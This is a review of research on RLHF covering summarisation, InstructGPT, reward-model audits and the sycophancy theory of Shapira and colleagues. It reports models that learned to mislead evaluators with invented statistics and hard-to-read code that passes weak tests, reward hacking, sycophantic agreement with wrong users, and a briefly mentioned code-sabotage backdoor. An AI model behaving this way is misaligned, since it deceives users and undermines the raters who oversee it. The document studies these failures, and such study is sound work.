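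The researchers kept about 123,000 posts whose authors had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first trained a model to imitate those summaries. They then trained a reward model on 64,832 comparisons and used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy against it.

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the posters 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate. They preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70 percent of the time, but these were also longer, which can let them cover more of a post. Adjusting for length reduced the figure to about 65 percent. Raters gave 45 percent of this policy's summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 23 percent of the posters' summaries. The policy also did well on news articles, despite never having trained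 on them. It did nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, while writing about half as much.

"Better than human" here means better than the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Human-written summaries can be a weak benchmark, as the news data show. Raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on the 7-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake and read a sample of 143 judgements, including 20 in which the opening sentences had won by at least 3 points. Of the 20 references in those cases, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were probably highlights that news sites had written for readers who could already see the headline. After an adjustment for length, the opening sentences scored 5.68, still slightly ahead of the references.

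Given this, some of the raters who preferred the copied news summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' "smart copiers" to the reference summaries may have been right.

The experiment also lacked an important baseline, a model trained to imitate good summaries written by the raters. Raters spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries, and the team couldn't afford to have them spend as many hours writing. The results therefore show that training on comparisons worked better than imitating summaries from the internet, but not that comparing is a better use of a rater's time than writing.

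The case for a learned reward over a hand-written one is stronger. ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with raters about 57 percent of the time on summaries by the imitation model, but only about 50 percent, or chance, on summaries by the policy trained with feedback. The reward model still agreed with raters 62 percent of the time on the policy's summaries. When the researchers used best-of-n to optimise each score, summary quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

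### The fall in quality, as people saw it

Stiennon and colleagues also used real raters to run the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues later simulated. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model at a range of KL coefficients, and asked raters to compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, raters' preference for them fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked the summaries less as the scores rose.

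The final policies in the study were 14 to 18 nats from the model they started from. The researchers also published samples from an overoptimised policy at 250 nats. It summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a misspelled and profane plea for help. It used nearly the same template for posts about a broken fridge, a bad roommate and a forgotten password. Each summary still conveyed the gist of its post, which presumably helped its score.

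This curve comes from one reward model and one task, but Dubois and colleagues later found the same rise and fall when crowdworkers judged responses to general instructions. The fall is a failure of the reward model, and the raters caught it. A developer who keeps showing people fresh samples will notice such a decline and can return to an earlier version of the policy.

The reward model would have been hard to fault beforehand. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2 percent of the time. But when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time,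 compared with 76.4 percent for people. A proxy can therefore be almost as accurate as a person on average and still err consistently in one direction, and training will push the policy in that direction.

### InstructGPT

Summarizing is a narrow task, and a rater can check a summary against a short post. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's online test page, from brainstorming to translation. In their best-known result, raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour.

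GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had only learned to continue text, and training it to imitate the raters' own answers had already closed part of its gap with InstructGPT. A harder test compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that the team had trained on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively. The collections mostly contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what customers asked for. Human judgement helped most on tasks with no correct answer to compute, such as open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57 percent.

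The raters who judged the models had also supplied the training labels, so the win rates might have reflected the tastes of 40 contractors. To check this, the team hired a second group that had produced no training data and had not taken the original screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original raters. The reward model lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on raters whose labels it hadn't been trained on. But the second group came through the same hiring firms, so these results support generalising to similar workers, not to everyone who uses the model.

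People can prefer a false answer, so Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. Raters made these judgements too, but with the source text in front of them. The size of the gain is less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while in the detailed results they call the improvement small but significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

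Truthfulness generally improved even though raters had put helpfulness first during training, probably because raters find an answer less helpful when they can see a mistake in it.

Other results suggest that InstructGPT had mainly become better at following instructions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

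Training also lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for sentences, and translating French to English. Mixing in further training on ordinary text reduced all these losses and raised the sentence-ending score above GPT-3's, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on the other two tasks. Raising the KL coefficient worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored reading comprehension. One likely reason is that the penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts, which seldom required these skills, and a small KL divergence on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee that a model is unchanged on others.

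The whole procedure was cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed.

Ouyang and colleagues also published some of InstructGPT's failures. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 replied with mystical nonsense about smelly feet. InstructGPT's answer was also wrong but sounded far more reasonable. It stated that some experts believe a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, listed other theories, and only then added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The researchers attributed this answer to a lack of training prompts with false premises. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that they had taught the model to hedge by telling raters to reward humility.

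### Later comparisons

Both studies used models that were small or primitive by current standards. Later evaluations by people have mostly repeated the basic finding, but with weaker results. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for GPT-3's. A model trained on summaries revised using just 100 pieces of written feedback reached 51 percent, a tie given the 5-point margin of error.

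These percentages are compatible with the 61 percent that Stiennon and colleagues reported for their smaller policy, because InstructGPT was a general assistant, the smaller policy only summarised, and different people judged the two. The result suggests that a choice between two outputs leaves out much of what a rater knows. Somebody who explains what is wrong with a summary may teach a model more than somebody who only picks the better of two.

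None of these comparisons can separate a better answer from a more convincing one. Raters can check a short summary against its source. With a long document or a difficult program, they may have to rely on how the answer sounds.

### Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

A language model might exploit a reader's lack of time, much as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited a bad camera angle. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with answer keys. They looked for "unintended sophistry", in which a model gets better at persuading people that it is right without being right more often, and without its developers wanting this.

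The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a collection of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

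The researchers used three reward signals:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies.
- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

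The third signal contained no human labels. Wen and colleagues chose it because their evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It imitated the evaluators' judgment of code reasonably well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

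The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and had people evaluate each model's answers before and after training. For QuALITY they hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For APPS they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know which version of a model had produced an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice.

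In all three settings, people approved of more outputs after training, but correctness hardly rose. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the change.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
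| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers 58.5 percent of the time, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

We can use the first two columns of figures to work out what kind of mistake increased. An evaluator errs either by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. The first mistake raises approval and the second lowers it. If correctness did not change at all, then

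rise in wrong outputs accepted = (rise in errors + rise in approval) / 2

rise in correct outputs rejected = (rise in errors − rise in approval) / 2

For APPS, the increase in bad programs that people accepted came to about 14.4 percent of all programs, and the increase in correct programs they rejected came to about 0.1 percent, so nearly all the new mistakes were bad programs that people accepted. For QuALITY with the general reward, wrong answers accepted rose by 8.4 percentage points, while correct answers rejected fell by 1.0. With the task-specific reward, both rose, by 10.8 and 4.8 points, so those evaluators had not simply become more trusting.

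Error rates rose for 71 percent of evaluators in the first setting, 76 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is solid for QuALITY (p = 0.003 for both rewards) and marginal for APPS (p = 0.049), which had only 10 evaluators. Evaluators did not put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both versions of the model, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

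The outputs suggest why people accepted them. The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might begin an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it kept to one side. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its evaluator easily found the error because the code was clearly laid out.

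As a control, the researchers trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. The problem therefore came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The control also confirmed that the training code could improve the models with a suitable reward.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to sabotage programs on a secret cue, and a probe had detected its flawed code almost perfectly. On the model trained with RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues concluded that methods tested on deliberately corrupted models may fail on models whose faults arise unintentionally. They described their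 training as a standard RLHF pipeline, and much of the paper's importance depends on that description being accurate.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the pipeline was far from standard. Their critique went online in December 2025 and later appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper in 2025. The three had planned to build on that paper and began by rerunning its code for QuALITY with the general reward model.

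At first the results matched, with the proxy reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions, so its answers hardly depended on what was asked. The published starting model had already chosen B 88.5 percent of the time, before any reinforcement learning.

Chandna and colleagues found the explanation in the code. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average passage. When they had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it rated about 86 to 88 percent of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

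Under these conditions, neither model could usually determine which answer was correct. The policy could raise its reward only by improving its argument, and the reward model could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The judge in Lang and colleagues' theory also lacks some of the relevant information, but here the policy lacked most of it too, so it had little opportunity to improve honestly.

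A careful reader of the original paper could have missed this, because an appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model without mentioning the story. The list looks like shorthand, since the appendix also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, and the policy did see part of it.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup. They gave both models the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't take in texts that long. They also made the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52 to about 50. The proxy reward rose too, since the policy could get more reward by answering correctly when the story was available.

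The researchers had changed several things at once, so they ran a further test with the new model and prompts but without the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But there was no longer any reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling as the proxy reward rose. This complicates their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment, because the text was missing in this test too. The newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference.

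Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, and a policy can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Only human evaluators could show whether the policy in this further test became more persuasive, and Chandna and colleagues did not recruit any. They reran one of the three settings. Their university computing budget allowed one run at a time, and each run took about three days on eight graphics processors.

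The repaired setup was also more favorable than much ordinary preference training. The prompts for the policy and the reward model stated that a checker would mark which quotations matched the story word for word, and few raters get that kind of help.

For APPS, they found milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense code, which could partly explain why the trained programs were hard to read. They didn't rerun this experiment, so it is unknown how much the limits mattered.

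### The reply on realism and intent

When Chandna and colleagues raised these points, the original team defended the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argued that a person with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without access to the article imitates realistic supervision. They pointed to earlier studies in which human judges also lacked the full text. They added that many developers shorten inputs because long ones are expensive, though the largest laboratories may not need to.

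The first argument is partly convincing. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the evaluators had three. They could search the passage but not read it all, so they too depended heavily on the argument they were given. Many real raters are in the same position when they judge a chatbot's summary of a long report.

The comparison with earlier studies is weaker. Chandna and colleagues note that in the main study the team relied on, judges could use other aids, such as debates between models and verified quotations. The reward model had no such aids. Time pressure on judges also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, since a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would let it read them.

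Wen and colleagues replied that they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. They regard a flawed reward as different from an instruction to mislead, and think the gap between their reward models and real people is wide enough to call the result unintended. This seems right about intent, since nobody designed the invented statistics, and they fooled people who had the passage at hand. But in the reply they also describe the work as a model organism, a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. In the paper, they had made the larger claim that the behaviour arises naturally from standard practice.

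The critique of the code does not invalidate the human measurements. Evaluators working for a bonus accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment therefore shows that persuasion learned from a poorly informed reward model can also work on people. It does not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues think the published effect sizes are probably much inflated.

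The APPS result is sounder than the QuALITY one. Its reward was weak by design, and the paper explained how it worked. Optimising against two easy tests produced programs that also passed the easy tests people wrote. Developers who train models on automatic code checks face the same risk whenever the checks are weak, even when no human preferences are involved.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. They doubt whether it happens with hired raters who judge answers under reasonable conditions. The obvious next experiment is to have people evaluate the repaired model with the same three minutes and the same answer key, but neither team has reported one.

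## Audits of preference data and reward models

Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but the researchers had to guess why from reading the outputs. An audit tests for causes directly. The auditor holds response quality fixed, varies one feature, such as length or tone, and checks whether raters or a reward model prefer one version. If they do, training will probably make responses more like that version, whether or not the change helps anyone.

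Holding quality fixed is difficult. Some auditors write pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as the same answer with and without padding. This isolates the feature, but the text is artificial. Others label the features of each response in existing preference data and estimate how much each feature matters when the rest are equal. This method uses realistic responses, but an unlabeled feature can distort the estimates.

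### Length

A longer answer often contains more information, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: human comparisons of answers to open questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes, and conversations with automatically generated preferences.

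PPO made answers longer on all three datasets, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers sorted the outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. On WebGPT, these within-band increases accounted for only 2 percent of the total gain in reward. The rest came from moving to longer answers, which the reward model already scored higher. The within-band share was 27 percent for the conversations and 53 percent for the technical answers, which had been close to the length limit before training.

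Next they discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the length-trained policy to the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the policy trained on the learned reward. For the conversations, the figures were 64 and 63 percent. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT, and these won only 48 percent of the time. Removing the KL penalty lowered the length-trained policy's win rate to 53 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

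The labels only mildly favored longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7 percent of the WebGPT labels. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. It remained unsure about most comparisons, and the few it predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. Most of its confident mistakes were cases where the longer answer had lost. When they balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. For the conversations, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing.

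Developers have since worked to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five open reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is right. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a right one that was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, chose the right answer about half the time when it was short and 84 percent of the time when it was padded. All four newer models chose the right answer less often when it was padded. One, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81 to 56 percent.

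These newer models do not always favor shorter responses. On a wider range of responses, the scores of one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, still correlated positively with length (0.27), though the longer responses may have been better. An audit on mathematics problems can therefore find a bias in the opposite direction from the one a developer would see in ordinary chat.

### Assertive tone and hidden errors

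Checking whether an answer is true takes raters more work than seeing how long it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find. They used hidden instructions to tell five language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

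| Tone requested | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by number of errors in exactly the wrong order. They found the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own figures rest on only about 60 answers per tone, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they weren't unbiased judges. But the elevenfold gap between their error count and the crowdworkers' count for authoritative answers is much harder to explain away.

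Assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that tone caused the higher ratings, since good answers may sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, one group marked ten kinds of error and another scored overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

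Asking raters about accuracy separately helps only partly. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different question. These were irrelevant but no less true, yet the raters marked them as less factual, so a bad overall impression had affected their judgement of accuracy.

Working conditions may introduce errors too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for the effects of prolonged stress on raters' choices. If stress pushes many raters in the same direction, collecting more labels won't average out the bias. The paper presents a hypothesis and a test plan, but no measurements yet.

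### Confidence

Reward models also give higher scores to confident wording, even when the content is identical. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A sensible reward model would rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. Hedging the right answer made the five models rank it above an unhedged wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both answers to a mathematics question were wrong, the four newer models scored the hedged one higher at most 6 percent of the time.

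The newer reward models penalised hedging even on questions they could not answer, where a preference for plain answers is harder to justify. On the mathematics questions they got wrong, they still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version at least 99 percent of the time.

Fein and colleagues also adapted a test from Leng and colleagues (2025). They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the right answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between favouring high confidence and being able to answer was 0.35 for the best model and zero for the worst. Training against such scores will tend to remove hedges regardless of how likely the policy is to be right. Instructions to raters can instead encourage hedging, as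 they seem to have done for InstructGPT.

They also found two less familiar biases. Reward models were more accurate when the right answer appeared in some positions of a multiple-choice list than in others, and they gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The second effect was weak on average, with correlations of about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

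### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* means endorsing a user's stated or implied view because it is the user's, even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants used that poet's name in their analysis, although they could identify the real author.

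To see whether human labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the rater's choice 71.3 percent of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did about as well, so the features captured most of what a reward model could learn.

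Sharma and colleagues found that, with other features equal, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. This was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The labels therefore favour agreement, but we can't tell from this study how much of the assistants' behaviour that explains.

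It also counted agreement with a correct user as matching the user's views. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it. The model's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 92 percent of a sample of 299 responses. They applied this method to Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF), votes by users of Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

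| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was right, which weakens the claim that raters generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception, since its users strongly favoured responses that endorsed their invalid moral claims. However, these are raw differences because the researchers, unlike Sharma and colleagues, did not control for other features of the responses.

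Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even warranted agreement can cause trouble later, because a reward model trained mostly on users who are right may learn that agreement itself is good. This is another case of causal Goodhart, with agreement in place of length. Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The team also trained a small model using AI judges, and the model endorsed wrong claims about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony than when they played those values down. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

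Current reward models are still biased toward agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then agreed with the user 24 to 63 percent of the time.

| Reward model | Chooses right answer, short | Chooses right answer, padded | Cost of hedging a right answer | Agrees with a wrong user |
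|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

The two Llama models are the same size, but one agreed nearly twice as often as the other with users who were wrong. Both are open models, and commercial laboratories' reward models may behave differently.

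### From a tilted reward to a sycophantic policy

Labels that favour agreement don't have to make a policy more sycophantic, because the reward also favours truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when they do. They consider a prompt in which the user makes a false claim. Let A be 1 if the response endorses the claim and 0 otherwise.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability by w = e^(r/β) and divides by Z, the average of w under the reference policy. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. Here β is still the coefficient itself.) The rate of agreement after training is therefore the reference policy's average of A × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate, which is the average of A, gives

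change in agreement = [average of (A × w) − average of A × average of w] / Z = Cov(A, w) / Z

Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than the others. The same formula applies to any other trait, such as length or hedging.

Since A is either 0 or 1, the result also has a simpler form. Write m₁ for the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ for that of the rest. Then

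new odds of agreement = old odds × m₁/m₀

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 40 percent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. At β = 0.25, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. The odds of agreement rise from 0.67 to 4.9, so the tuned policy agrees 83 percent of the time. If corrections score 0.5 higher instead, agreement falls to 8 percent.

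Shapira and colleagues note that a policy is largely protected if it almost never agrees with the false claim before training. This protection weakens under harder optimisation. If the policy in the example initially agreed 1 percent of the time, training would raise that to only 7 percent at β = 0.25, but to 60 percent at β = 0.1.

**The mean-gap condition.** When optimisation is light, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

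change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of the rest) / β

where p is the original rate of agreement. To predict the direction, we need only compare the two mean rewards. Under harder optimisation, rare high scores can reverse it. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth is so good that it scores 3. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 2 training raises it from 40 to 45 percent. At β = 0.5 the excellent corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 11 percent. A few unusually persuasive flatteries could have the opposite effect.

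Best-of-n follows a similar rule. If U is the proportion of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one, then

change in agreement = n × Cov(A, U^(n−1))

As n grows, U^(n−1) becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring responses, so the outcome depends on whether agreement is more common among those top responses than among responses in general.

**From raters to the gap.** The mean gap comes from comparisons between a response that agrees and one that corrects. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, log(P/(1 − P)). If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, this equals the difference between the two rewards. Averaging over all such pairs, we get

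mean reward gap = average log-odds that raters choose agreement

If all pairs are alike, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing response 62 percent of the time. In the example, this moderate preference doubled the policy's rate of agreement.

When raters' preferences vary from pair to pair, the average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the majority's choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in 90 percent of pairs, but 1 percent of the time in the rest, where that response endorses something dangerous. Raters then choose agreement in 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so light optimisation would reduce agreement.

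Real raters won't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues proved that the gap is still positive if the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on these pairs, and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, the average log-odds would have to exceed 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55.5 percent of the time.

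Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false claim. Agreeing can seem kinder, or the rater may hold the same false belief. Shared false beliefs should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as chatbot users do. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture. The Chatbot Arena figures are consistent with it, but that dataset differs from the others in many other ways.

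Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour responses that agree with the user. They used question-answering prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them all. The supportive responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

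They then applied best-of-n to a different language model's responses. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and decreased on the others. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses, so the theory nearly guarantees this outcome if the two language models write similar responses. The test is useful mainly because it shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses predicted how sycophancy would change in another's.

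The 30 to 40 percent figure is less secure. The supportive and corrective responses came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for their length or tone. Reward models react strongly to confident wording, so some of the tilt may have nothing to do with agreement. All three reward models are also old, and at least one prompt was about the model's favourite colour, where agreeing with the user is harmless.

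The result helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise under optimisation while others fell. Suppose 35 percent of prompts have a tilt of 0.5 towards agreement and the rest have the same tilt against it. Training at β = 0.25 would then more than double agreement on the first group, but average agreement would fall from 40 to 34 percent, so a developer who tracked only the average would record an improvement.

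### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false claim, with

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the running example this is 0.25 × log(e²) = 0.5, which exactly cancels the tilt and keeps agreement at 40 percent. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy does, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution. The penalty changes the balance between agreement and correction but leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, so the policy still learns to write better corrections. It doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before training.

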